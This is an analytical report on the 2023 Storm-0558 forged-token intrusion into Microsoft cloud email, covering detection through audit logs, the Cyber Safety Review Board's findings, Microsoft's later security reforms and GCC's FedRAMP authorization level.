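The stolen key exposed only applications that used version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol, because version 1.0 did not rely on it. They included Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, as well as other companies' services that let customers log in with a Microsoft account. Wiz considered it a misconfiguration for a work-account application to use the common list, but also thought Microsoft's documentation was unclear about when to use that list.

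Wiz wrote that millions of applications had been potentially vulnerable. This is a rough upper limit that includes any application that might have trusted the key, and Wiz did not report finding that anyone had broken into them. For many of these applications, only personal accounts were at risk, which is less serious for a government department than the loss of its official mail.

Wiz also warned that applications might still be at risk after Microsoft withdrew the key. Applications often store copies of public keys so that they don't have to download them for every login. An application that never updated its copy could still accept logins signed with the stolen key after Microsoft had removed it from the list. Microsoft advises developers to refresh these copies at least once a day. An intruder might also have used an earlier login to create another way into an application, which would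 still work after the key was withdrawn.

Microsoft called many of the claims in Wiz's report "speculative and not evidence-based" in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too*. It also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the same technique on more accounts after it invalidated the key. A spokesperson later described Wiz's findings as "hypothetical attack scenarios" that Microsoft had not seen in practice, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted*.

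Shir Tamari, who wrote the Wiz report, told CyberScoop that he had reviewed his findings with a technical team at Microsoft. He said the engineers corrected parts of his analysis and "eventually they approved everything". Microsoft would not answer detailed questions about its role in the report, but Wiz had publicly thanked Microsoft's team for helping check the technical details. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee who later praised Microsoft's openness, called the Wiz analysis "unimpeachable".

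Wiz's and Microsoft's accounts are mostly compatible. Wiz described which applications the key could have opened, and Microsoft replied that it had not seen Storm-0558 open them. Both companies had commercial reasons for their emphasis, since Wiz sells cloud security and Microsoft had customers to reassure. But Wiz had the better case on the technical question, and in its statements Microsoft did not identify a specific error in Wiz's analysis.

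In its September 2023 report, Microsoft supported an important part of that case by confirming that the libraries had not checked whether a key belonged to the right identity system. Any application that relied on them alone could therefore have had the same flaw as Exchange Online. But Computer Weekly pointed out that the report did not address whether other applications had been at risk. CISA also reviewed Microsoft's public statements and told the Board that the company needed to be clearer about what else the key allowed the group to do.

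In 2024 the Board agreed with Wiz that Storm-0558 could have used the key to enter other cloud applications, both Microsoft's and other companies'. Some trusted the key by design because they served consumers, while others trusted it by mistake because they did not check tokens properly.

Microsoft's confidence that the group used the key only against Exchange Online is reasonable, at least for Microsoft's own services. Microsoft's identity system had stopped signing tokens with the 2016 key, so any new token with that key's identifier had to be a forgery. Investigators could search for the identifier instead of separating the group's tokens from millions of genuine ones. Gaps in the logs, which Wiz had asked about, would still limit that search.

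The evidence is much weaker for applications run by other companies. Storm-0558 could create a token on its own computer and send it straight to an application, so Microsoft's identity system would have no record of issuing it. The owner would have to find the forgery in the application's logs, and Wiz found that most owners did not record the token or the key that signed it. Williams told CyberScoop that he doubted either the developers or Microsoft had the necessary logs. For many of these applications, nobody is likely to establish whether the group used the key against them.

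## How a customer's log rule found the intrusion

Exchange Online accepted the forged tokens but logged what the group did with them. The State Department paid extra for one such log, MailItemsAccessed, and its security staff had written their own rules for searching it. In mid-June 2023, the staff found through these rules that an unfamiliar application was opening diplomats' mail.

### What the log records

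Exchange Online adds an entry to MailItemsAccessed whenever a mail program opens or downloads items from a mailbox. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) explains that the detail depends on the program. Outlook on the web opens messages one at a time, and the log records each one. The desktop version of Outlook copies whole folders, and the log records only the folder, because listing every message would take up too much space. If an intruder copied a folder, investigators have to assume the intruder took everything in it.

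Each entry also gives the user, the network address, the session and the AppId, which identifies the application that opened the mail. Storm-0558 could put any diplomat's name in a forged token, but it still needed an application to fetch the mail. The AppId in the State Department's log belonged to an application that didn't normally open mailboxes there, according to CISA and FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023).

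If a mailbox produces more than 1,000 log entries in less than 24 hours, Exchange Online stops recording this activity for the next 24 hours. Microsoft says this happens to fewer than one percent of mailboxes, so CISA suggests treating the cutoff itself as a possible sign of an intruder. But investigators would still not know what the intruder read while the log was off.

### Big Yellow Taxi

The department's security operations center, the team that watches its networks for intruders, had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. It used the log to list every application that opened mail in the department and work out how each normally behaved. Its rules raised an alert when something departed from this baseline. The staff called one of these rules "Big Yellow Taxi".

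If only Outlook, a phone app and an archiving tool normally open an agency's mail, an entry with a fourth AppId would set off an alert, whichever user it named and even if the token appeared valid. The rule works regardless of how an intruder got in. But a harmless new application could also set it off, so someone has to investigate each alert.

Big Yellow Taxi had produced false alarms before, and the activity in June could have been normal. The staff rated it a moderate-level event, but they contacted Microsoft that day, the Friday before a holiday weekend, and worked on the case through the weekend.

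The department may have caught the group quickly. It told the FBI on 21 June that the intruders had been in its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If that early account was right, the first warning came about two days after they entered the department's mailboxes. The group had been reading other victims' mail since May.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought this log, and that few organizations with the log studied it in detail. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity.

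CISA also tested whether the group could have avoided leaving log entries. The agency generated its own tokens in Outlook on the web and used them to download mail through the same interface the group had used. Investigators later examined the group's tools and found that the test had matched the group's method except for forging the tokens. CISA concluded that the group could not have taken the mail without generating MailItemsAccessed entries.

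The test shows that the evidence would have been there, but not that a rule like State's would always detect it. An intruder who knew which applications an agency used might imitate one of them. Microsoft describes Storm-0558 as "keenly aware" of its targets' logging policies, so the group may well try this in future.

### From the first alerts to the forged tokens

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
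| 15 May | Storm-0558 first enters mailboxes, by Microsoft's dating |
| 6 June | The group enters Commerce Department mail |
| 15 June | The State Department notices unusual access to its mail |
| 16 June | Big Yellow Taxi raises several alerts, and State contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | State establishes that the group has entered six accounts |
| 23 June | Microsoft tells Commerce that it is a victim |
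| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key, according to the Board |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the group is forging tokens |
| 27 June | Microsoft gives the incident its highest severity rating |

Microsoft soon recognized Storm-0558, partly from the servers it was using. The company believes that an earlier disruption had forced the group onto simpler infrastructure that was easier to identify. But Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on the department's devices. This was a reasonable guess, since the group had stolen tokens before, but it misdirected the investigation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's advice.

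On 21 June, after serving legal process, the US government obtained a copy of the disk from one of Storm-0558's servers from the American company that hosted it. CISA and the FBI analyzed the copy separately, and it led the State Department to the last of its thirteen compromised accounts.

Meanwhile, Microsoft's analysts were tracing the credentials that the group had used inside Exchange Online. Exchange Online normally derives these from tokens issued by the enterprise identity system, but the analysts could not match them to any tokens in that system's logs. They suspected that the group had stolen an enterprise signing key, then found that it was using a consumer key. After an overnight investigation on 26 June, Microsoft was confident that the group was forging tokens. It gave the incident its top severity rating, SEV-0, which brought in its most senior leaders and board of directors.

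The date of 24 June is hard to fit into this sequence, and elsewhere the Board writes that Microsoft identified the key first and then revoked it. CISA repeats the date in its playbook without explanation. But the advisory that CISA and the FBI published on 12 July 2023 agrees with Microsoft's later dates for blocking the forged tokens and then replacing the key. The Board's date may refer to an earlier precaution that nobody has described publicly, or it may be wrong.

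### What Microsoft could have noticed

Microsoft's analysts uncovered the forgery by comparing the credentials in use with the tokens the company's identity system had issued. Before the State Department called, Microsoft had no automatic check that made this comparison. The Board concluded that the company could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion on its own if it had looked for tokens that didn't match the way its systems generate them.

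Some other cloud providers make this easier by adding proprietary data to every token, so a forged token without the data stands out. The Board acknowledges that a thief who studied enough genuine tokens could learn to copy the data, so a provider can use it as an alarm but shouldn't rely on it to keep intruders out.

Storm-0558's tokens for government mailboxes were obviously flawed because they named enterprise users but were signed with a consumer key from 2016. Microsoft wrote that none of its systems signs tokens this way. Its identity system no longer signed with that key at all, so investigators could treat every use of it as hostile. The group kept trying to use the key after Microsoft had withdrawn it, and these failed requests helped the company work out how far the intrusion had spread. Microsoft also obtained the malware that the group used to sign its tokens.

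Microsoft could have looked for the same combination in May with a standing alert for consumer signatures on enterprise tokens. The alert would have needed no baseline of normal behavior, and it should have produced few false alarms because no genuine token had this combination. But an engineer who thought of writing it might also have noticed that Exchange Online should be rejecting the tokens. An alert for any use of a retired key would not have required anyone to suspect the validation flaw, and it could also have caught the forgeries for personal accounts.

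Customers could not run either check because they had no record of which tokens Microsoft had issued. They also couldn't tell from their logs how the tokens in the intrusion were related. The State Department had to infer from an unusual AppId what Microsoft could have seen in the token.

### Victims without the premium license

MailItemsAccessed was part of Purview Audit (Premium), which the State Department had through a government subscription called G5. FedRAMP had authorized the email service even though this log cost extra. The Commerce Department did not have G5. When Microsoft told Commerce about the intrusion on 23 June, the department asked for the logs, and Microsoft turned on premium logging. But the new log only covered activity from then on, so it could not show what the group had already done.

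Microsoft initially told Commerce that the group had accessed and taken its data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed that the group first got in on 6 June, more than two weeks before Commerce heard about it. The department collected the affected users' devices, suspended their mailboxes and searched its network for addresses Microsoft had supplied. Because it had only part of the data, it could not make its own full assessment of the breach, including any effect on its bureaus.

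The British victims did not have the enhanced logs either, so the NCSC struggled to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts in Britain and later found more. The NCSC also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised environment or leave it running to study the intruders and make sure they did not return.

It is unclear how much of the missing data Microsoft had. The Board reports that the company "had not collected and did not possess" the earlier premium logs for Commerce. But Microsoft told the department that some of its information came from additional logging available to its own security teams. According to CISA, Microsoft identified the victims by searching for MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application codes. This suggests it had some of these entries even for customers who had not paid for them.

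At least one other claim in CISA's account of the breach is doubtful. CISA wrote that the group obtained the key in late 2021, but Microsoft told the Board that it did not know the date. The Board interviewed Microsoft and Commerce, so it is probably the better source on what Commerce could get. Either way, Commerce and the British victims depended on Microsoft, whose mistakes had let the group in, to tell them what had happened in their mailboxes.

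Even customers with premium logs could not look back very far. Microsoft's crash-dump account, published in September 2023, raised the possibility of access since 2021. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), noted that companies with the cheaper E3 license could by then search their logs back only to June 2023. Those with E5, the commercial counterpart of G5, could search back to September 2022. A company could search back to 2021 only if it had set up the premium logging properly before then or had been copying its logs to another system since that year.

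Many individual victims had trouble recognizing that they were victims. Microsoft contacted them by text message, by email to their recovery addresses and through pop-ups in an authenticator app, but some took the warnings for spam and ignored them. The FBI then decided to notify every account owner it had identified. Legal restrictions initially kept Microsoft from telling agencies which of their employees had mail stolen from personal accounts, which delayed the agencies' help.

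### Which logs became free

Lawmakers publicly criticized Microsoft for charging for the logs, and in July 2023 the company agreed to provide them at no extra cost, CIO Dive reports. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* presents the change as a response to growing threats from foreign states, made in coordination with CISA. Neowin's *Microsoft will give its enterprise customers access to more cloud security logs* quotes the company's announcement that customers with Purview Audit (Standard), the basic version, would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of data.

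Microsoft began rolling out the expanded logs in September 2023. In February 2024, CISA announced that they would be available that month to every federal agency using Purview Audit, regardless of license. Commercial customers worldwide had them by May, and Microsoft completed the rollout in June 2024. It automatically turned on most of the logs for customers with E3 or G3 licenses and above. Some cheaper business licenses gave access to audit logs, but as of January 2025 administrators still had to turn them on.

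Administrators also have to turn on the logs of what users search for in Exchange Online and SharePoint. These logs record the exact words an intruder typed, which can reveal what the intruder was after. But once administrators turn on the Exchange search log for a mailbox, Microsoft stops managing the default log settings for the owner's activity there, so administrators may have to add any new types of log entry themselves.

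Standard customers' logs now last 180 days by default instead of 90. Premium customers already had a year and could pay to keep logs for up to ten years, according to the blog post *News richer log data 180 day retention for Purview Audit Standard* (2023). A federal agency that relies on the 180-day default has only about a fifth of the history it is required to keep. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to keep Microsoft audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search.

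Agencies can meet the requirement by setting a longer retention period or copying their logs elsewhere. CISA warned that the expanded logs could increase data volume as much as tenfold, and said that neither it nor the Office of Management and Budget would cover the extra storage cost. The Board wanted FedRAMP to go further than Microsoft's voluntary change and require providers to give customers such logs for free.

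If Commerce had had the free logs in 2023, it could have checked Microsoft's dates and seen which messages the group had opened, but it might not have noticed the intrusion sooner. CISA's playbook gives no standard alert thresholds because normal activity differs between organizations, and it says investigators typically use MailItemsAccessed after removing an intruder. An agency that wants early warning still has to work out its own baseline and have staff to investigate alerts, which smaller agencies may find difficult.

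There is little evidence on how much agencies use the logs. The playbook, published in January 2025, draws on feedback from several federal agencies that used an earlier version, but it doesn't include a count of how many have built working alerts. Its answers to common questions suggest that some were still having basic problems. Users reported that they could see only some of the expected events, or that entries lost data when copied into Splunk, a widely used log-analysis product. Customers on GCC, the government cloud that Storm-0558 reportedly breached, could not yet connect Microsoft's XDR threat-detection tools to Sentinel, the company's own log-analysis service. Some of these problems may have gone away by late 2026, but the playbook at least shows that the logs were not easy to use even after they became free.

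## What the Review Board found, and what Microsoft did

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have happened. It also judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. The Department of Homeland Security published the findings on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email*. The Board gave seven reasons:

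1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not notice the theft of its own signing key and learned of the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network.
5. It left an inaccurate explanation of the theft uncorrected for months.
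6. Hackers working for a different country broke into its corporate email, in a separate incident that it disclosed in January 2024.
7. So many essential services depend on its products that it has to meet the highest standards of security.

The first five reasons provide most of the support for the Board's conclusion. The Board did not investigate the January 2024 incident, which was outside its brief, and the seventh reason explains why Microsoft should meet a high standard without showing that it fell short of one.

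The Board concluded that Microsoft's culture gave too little priority to security investment and risk management. It accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable, and based this conclusion on the pattern of failings, especially Microsoft's decision to stop rotating consumer keys in 2021 without making automatic rotation a priority. The conclusion is less certain than the technical findings because the Board published no budgets, staffing figures or internal messages to show how Microsoft's managers had weighed security against other goals.

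Microsoft's conduct after the breach, when it knew how serious the matter was, may be the best evidence about its culture. Early in the review, it told the Board that the errors in its September 2023 post about the theft were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers needed accurate facts to judge their own risk.

The Board contrasted this with an email that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent to the whole company in 2002, telling staff to choose security whenever it competed with new features. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and to hold senior managers to it. It suggested that Microsoft consider giving security work priority over new cloud features in the meantime.

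### Was the breach preventable?

To support its verdict, the Board listed several things Microsoft could have done differently and what each would have changed. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

Manual rotation would have retired the 2016 key before 2023, but it might not have prevented the breach, because the group might then have stolen a different key. The 2016 key's certificate ran for five years. If Microsoft had replaced the key on time, in March 2021, with one that had the same lifespan, the new key would have worked until 2026. The group could have stolen that key instead if the theft took place during its 2021 break-in, as Microsoft suspects.

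Frequent automatic rotation would have been far more useful. With monthly rotation, a key stolen in August 2021 would have stopped working well before Microsoft moved its mail systems to the common key list in 2022. Rotation would not have stopped a thief who could return for each new key. Microsoft knows of no break-in by the group after August 2021, but it can't rule one out because it doesn't know how the key was stolen.

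The claim about token validation is the strongest, because the missing check would have kept the forged tokens out of government mailboxes no matter how or when the group got the key, though it would not have protected the personal accounts.

The Board also wrote that Microsoft could "likely" have stopped or detected the intrusion by looking for tokens that its own systems would not have produced. That claim is well founded, because no genuine token combined a consumer signature with an enterprise user. How much mail this check would have protected would have depended on how quickly Microsoft responded. An alert in mid-May would have come about four weeks before the group entered the State Department's mailboxes, if the department's early dating of that entry was right.

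Finally, the Board claimed that controls used by other providers could have blocked or detected the attack. This claim is too general to test without looking at the individual controls. The Board sensibly did not claim that finding the compromised laptop in 2021 would have prevented the breach, since nobody has shown that the two intrusions were connected.

It is fair to call the breach of government email "preventable", because Microsoft could have stopped the stolen key from opening those mailboxes with a check that its own documentation described. It is much harder to say whether Microsoft could have prevented the theft of the key, because nobody knows how it happened.

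### Eight designs for identity systems

The Board recommended eight designs to cloud providers and wrote that at least one major provider already used each. It claimed every one would have helped prevent, limit or detect this breach.

| Design | How it works | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | The provider records every token it issues and refuses any that it has no record of | Exchange Online refuses the forged tokens |
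| Automated key rotation | Software replaces the keys often, for example monthly | The 2016 key stops working years earlier |
| Keys scoped to one customer | Each customer's tokens need that customer's own key | One stolen key no longer opens mailboxes at 22 organizations |
| Bound tokens | A token works only for a particular request or session | The group can't reuse a token copied from another session |
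| Common validation libraries | All of the provider's services check tokens with the same code | Exchange Online makes the same checks as other services |
| Isolated key storage | Keys stay in a separate system that releases as little as possible | The group has more trouble stealing the key |
| Linkable tokens | Logs connect all the tokens that come from one login | Investigators can trace the group's tokens to a common source |
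| Proprietary data in tokens | The provider adds data of its own to each token | Forged tokens without the data set off an alert |

Stateful tokens would have made the most difference. Suppose Ana Reyes, the invented diplomat in the earlier example, logs in and receives token number 7041. The identity system stores the number and a fingerprint of the token's contents. A thief forges a token in her name and signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, but the mail service looks up the token, finds no record of it and refuses it. If the thief copies the number from her genuine token, the fingerprint doesn't match. The same lookup would have protected the personal accounts, which correct validation alone could not have done.

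Stateful tokens make a service depend on a database that has to be fast and always available, whereas the service can check an ordinary signed token by itself, using a public key it already has. The Board notes that stateful tokens cannot work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins, so those applications would still have been exposed to the stolen key.

The provider also has to look up each token in the database before exchanging it for another. Storm-0558 used its forged token to get through the login process and then obtained a real Exchange Online token from a Microsoft interface. Microsoft had issued that second token, so it would have been in the database, and checking only that token would not have stopped the attack.

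Scoped keys would have helped less than the table suggests. The 2016 key was already limited to consumer accounts, but Exchange Online did not enforce the limit. If every customer had a separate key but all the keys were on one list, a service that skipped the same check would accept any customer's key for any other customer's mail. Services have to enforce the scope, for instance by fetching keys from a separate list for each customer. A provider would also have to divide its consumer accounts, which at Microsoft all belong to one tenant.

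Common libraries have a similar weakness. Microsoft's own libraries lacked the check that would have stopped the group, so using one of them everywhere could have spread the flaw to more services. But engineers would have had only one library to test and repair, which would have simplified Microsoft's work in 2023.

The Board's claim is weakest for bound tokens, because someone who has stolen the signing key can forge a token and bind it to their own session. Token binding would mostly have spared investigators, such as Britain's NCSC, their fruitless search for stolen tokens.

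Several of these designs need agreement across the industry. The Board urged providers to adopt Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, an emerging standard for bound tokens, and another standard that lets services warn each other about suspicious sessions. It also asked the bodies that set login standards such as OpenID Connect to cover key rotation, key scope and stateful tokens.

### What Microsoft's competitors told the Board

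The Board relied mainly on three of Microsoft's competitors for evidence that safer designs were practical. Google rebuilt its identity system after it was attacked in Operation Aurora in 2009. It told the Board that it uses stateful tokens as much as possible, rotates keys automatically where it can, and has shortened how long its remaining stateless tokens stay valid. It also introduced hardware-backed second factors to protect the identity system.

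Amazon Web Services described a system in which each customer's users have their own secret keys. The user's software derives a narrower signing key from the secret and signs each request with it. A thief who copies a signed request can only repeat the same action. Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys and to sign every request. In both systems, a key stolen from one customer shouldn't open another customer's account.

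Google is the closest comparison, since it also runs email for both consumers and organizations. The Amazon and Oracle systems are better suited to software that sends requests to a cloud platform. A diplomat who reads her mail in a browser doesn't normally have her own signing key, so Microsoft could not simply have copied either system for Outlook on the web.

The footnotes for all three descriptions cite only the companies' own meetings with the Board. The companies compete with Microsoft and had an incentive to present their designs well. The breach also made the comparison uneven, because investigators had spent months uncovering the faults in Microsoft's system, while its competitors could describe how theirs were supposed to work. The phrases "as much as possible" and "where possible" may cover some large exceptions at Google.

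The comparison is still good evidence that alternatives to Microsoft's design existed in 2023. Amazon's and Oracle's customers use their request signing every day, so those two companies are very unlikely to have made it up for the Board. The comparison is weaker evidence that Microsoft's competitors were safer overall, and the Board did not claim that any one of them used all eight designs.

### The Board's independence

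Some of the federal agencies represented on the Board had a stake in its findings. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each had an official on the Board and also gave it evidence. The Board recommended new duties for CISA, including leading a task force on logging. The government had also chosen to keep its email in Microsoft's cloud, which gave officials a reason to focus on Microsoft's mistakes.

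The four outside members came from a bank, Verizon, a policy organization and the Center for Internet Security. They served as individuals, and none worked for a competing cloud provider.

Microsoft itself supplied most of the damaging facts, which is a better answer to the charge of bias. The Board's footnotes cite interviews with Microsoft for the manual key system, the end of rotation in 2021, the missing alerts for old keys, the inadequate libraries and the lack of evidence for the crash dump. A biased panel might have judged these facts too harshly, but it did not need Microsoft's rivals to establish them.

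A more serious limit is that the Board relied on voluntary cooperation. When it asked Microsoft about correcting the September 2023 post, the company replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. The Board's leaders still believed that Microsoft had answered all their questions as well as it could.

The Board also judged Microsoft with hindsight, since it already knew which old key and which missing check had mattered. Microsoft's engineers in 2021 were managing thousands of other risks, and the Board did not examine how many of those they had handled well. This weakens the verdict on culture more than the verdict on the key, because Microsoft had already planned to retire that key and automate rotation. Its staff did not need hindsight to see the risk.

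### Disclosure and other duties

Much of the Board's advice to providers is about what they tell others about an attack. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA because it was still unsure of the cause. It also named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first public post without warning the department.

The Board wants providers to tell agencies and customers early what they know and don't know, and to correct important errors promptly. It also wants American providers to report every suspected state attack on their systems to the US government, even when no law requires it.

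Cloud providers don't always publish a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalog of software flaws, when they can repair a flaw without any action by customers. The Board argued that this makes it hard for customers to judge the risk of depending on a provider. It also recommended that providers publish CVEs for all such flaws, including the one in Exchange Online.

The Board proposed a phone alert for victims, modeled on the "amber alerts" that American authorities use for missing children, because many people had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. It wants providers to keep customers' access logs for at least six months by default, and wants those logs to include access by the provider's own staff. It also advised large companies to look for intruders in businesses they buy, and warned that attackers may strike between the announcement of a sale and its completion.

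The Board addressed its remaining recommendations to the government, including FedRAMP and the agency that writes the control catalog.

### Microsoft's reply and the Secure Future Initiative

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified before the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 June 2024 and accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. Microsoft had previously called the errors in the September post immaterial. Smith's testimony left little of the Board's factual account in dispute.

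Microsoft had been working on repairs for several months when the Board reported. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft planned to move signing keys into hardware security modules and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a machine processes it. Charlie Bell, the head of Microsoft's security business, promised to replace keys automatically and often, with no possibility of human access.

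Microsoft finished the first part of this work in September 2024. TechTarget quotes Bell as saying that both identity systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their keys in a hardware-based service, in both the public and US government clouds. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the company had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential machines.

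The share of enterprise tokens that Microsoft's own applications check with standard libraries has grown as well:

| Microsoft's report | Enterprise tokens checked with standard libraries | Enterprise signing machines moved to confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Over 73% | No figure |
| April 2025 | 90% | Migration under way |
| November 2025 | Over 94% | About 95% |

All these figures come from Microsoft, which chooses the objectives and measures its own progress. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) announced a fourth report but gave no newer figure for either measure. It put the isolation of credentials that an intruder could use to move between environments at 98.7 percent, up from about 94 percent in April 2025. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three nearing completion and twelve with significant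 progress.

The figures are least informative about the designs that would limit the damage from another stolen key. In its November 2025 summary, Microsoft claimed "high coverage for critical tokens" for stateful validation and wrote that it had divided up "many key types" so that each key covers less, but it gave no percentage for either. It also called for "rapid and automatic" key rotation without giving an interval. Outsiders could estimate it by comparing copies of Microsoft's public key lists over time, as Wiz did in 2023.

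Microsoft has also adopted some of the Board's advice on logging and disclosure. It aims to keep its own security logs for at least two years, though in November 2025 only about 72 percent of its services fully met its standard for log format. Between January and November 2025, it published 53 CVEs for cloud flaws that customers did not need to fix.

*Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Bell as saying that the improvements address the methods "that we suspect the actor used" in 2023. Microsoft still could not confirm how the key was stolen, but hardware storage and fast rotation are good protection against many possible ways of stealing a key, including the one Microsoft considers most likely.

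The 94 percent figure should be treated with more caution because it counts tokens, which gives popular services much more weight than obscure ones. An attacker can choose to target an obscure service. If the last six percent of tokens go to old services with their own validation code, the most dangerous mistakes may remain there.

### Two later tests

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into highly sensitive corporate email accounts. The US government attributes the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March, Microsoft said the group had also accessed some of the company's source code and internal systems. The Board took the breach as a sign that Microsoft had still not given security the priority it needed.

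Microsoft disclosed the incident less than three months after launching the Secure Future Initiative, so it is a poor test of that program. The Board's short account of the incident doesn't mention forged tokens or a stolen signing key, but it does suggest that Microsoft's weaknesses went beyond one old consumer key.

A flaw found in July 2025 provides further evidence about the repairs. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes how he could have taken control of almost any organization's tenant in Entra, Microsoft's enterprise identity system. When Microsoft's services contacted one another, they used undocumented credentials called Actor tokens to act for users. An old interface to Entra accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema could therefore use a token from his own test tenant to access someone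 else's, even as an administrator.

This was the same kind of error as in 2023. Exchange Online had accepted a valid signature without checking whether the key was allowed to sign for that organization. The old Entra interface accepted a valid token without checking whether it belonged to the organization whose data was being opened. In 2025, however, an attacker would not have needed to steal a key, so Microsoft's progress in storing keys in hardware and rotating them would not have helped.

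Customers would also have had trouble noticing an attack. Microsoft kept no log when it issued Actor tokens, and reading data through the old interface left no record for the customer, though changing data usually did. A rule like the State Department's Big Yellow Taxi would probably have detected nothing until the intruder moved on to email. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but Mollema doesn't explain how complete those records were.

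Mollema thought Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud, because they have their own signing keys. He could not test this because he had no access to one. GCC, which is built on the commercial cloud, may not have had that protection.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August the company also stopped applications from using their own credentials to request Actor tokens for the old interface. Mollema published his account on 17 September.

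Microsoft published a CVE for the flaw on 4 September, as the Board had recommended for cloud flaws of this kind. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10. But a CVE is of limited use to customers if it doesn't make the danger clear, and SecurityWeek argued that Microsoft's notice, which told customers they didn't need to do anything, disguised how much harm a hostile state could have done with the flaw.

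Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw had gone unnoticed throughout the Secure Future Initiative, which was about twenty months old by then. One flaw cannot show that the program failed, since any identity system of this size will have some, and the three-day repair is impressive. But Microsoft had known since 2023 how much damage a missing check on a token's origin could do, and an outsider still found this one first. The flaw was in an old interface, and a high average for token validation is a poor measure of the risk there.

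### The Board after January 2025

The Board might have been able to examine these repairs, but on 20 January 2025 Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including those on the Board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes his memo, which gives "eliminating the misuse of resources" as one of the aims.

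The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies (nine, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive). A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the review was still at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, who had left the Board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start from scratch. The removals had "significantly impacted" the investigation, according to a letter to the department dated 29 January and published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025).

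Huffman's order removed the Board's members but did not abolish the Board, whose future role Cybersecurity Dive described as uncertain. There is no public sign that the department has since appointed new members or that the Board has completed the Salt Typhoon review. No other outside body appears to have examined Microsoft's identity systems with access comparable to the Board's, so the public evidence for the repairs comes mostly from Microsoft's own reports and from researchers such as Mollema who happen to find a flaw.

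## What the authorization checked, and why it did not stop the breach

According to ProPublica, Storm-0558 read the American officials' mail in GCC, which FedRAMP had authorized years before the breach. Most of the failures were in areas where FedRAMP's requirements were vague or missing, or in systems its assessors may never have examined. A stricter impact level would probably have made little difference.

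### Moderate or High

The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services issued the first authorization for GCC, at the Moderate level, in November 2014. Birkholz and Kumar, two managers on Microsoft's Office 365 team, announced that an accredited assessor, Dynamic Research Corporation, had completed the tests. Federal Times reported that no other cloud email service had a FedRAMP authorization yet and that the department planned to move 125,000 accounts to GCC.

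Microsoft later associated GCC with the High level. Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC*, a service description for customers, claims support for FedRAMP "at a High Impact level". Microsoft (2021) used similar language in a privacy assessment attached to its FedRAMP security plan, one of the few parts of the package that outsiders can read. The assessment covers GCC, GCC High and the Defense Department's cloud together. It describes the safeguards for each of sixteen components that handle personal data with the same sentence, which says that Microsoft applies controls for High data.

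Other evidence points to Moderate. Wakeman (2024), a Microsoft security architect, wrote in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* that the FedRAMP Marketplace listed GCC at Moderate, with authorizations from more than 30 agencies. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) also treated the service as Moderate in its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2022), which tells agencies not to put data above that level into Office 365. Microsoft's 2021 document contains the same sentence with "High" in place of "Moderate", so USDA may have copied an older Microsoft text without checking it. In March 2022 USDA still called Microsoft's chat product Lync Online, although Microsoft had renamed it in 2015.

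The FedRAMP Marketplace is better evidence of GCC's authorization level in 2023. In mid-2026, FedRAMP's *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services* listed GCC as Moderate, certified as of 20 November 2014, with 97 authorizations. A second entry under the same title, for GCC at High, was still in process and had no authorizations. If GCC had already been authorized at High in 2023, Microsoft probably would not have needed to start the process again.

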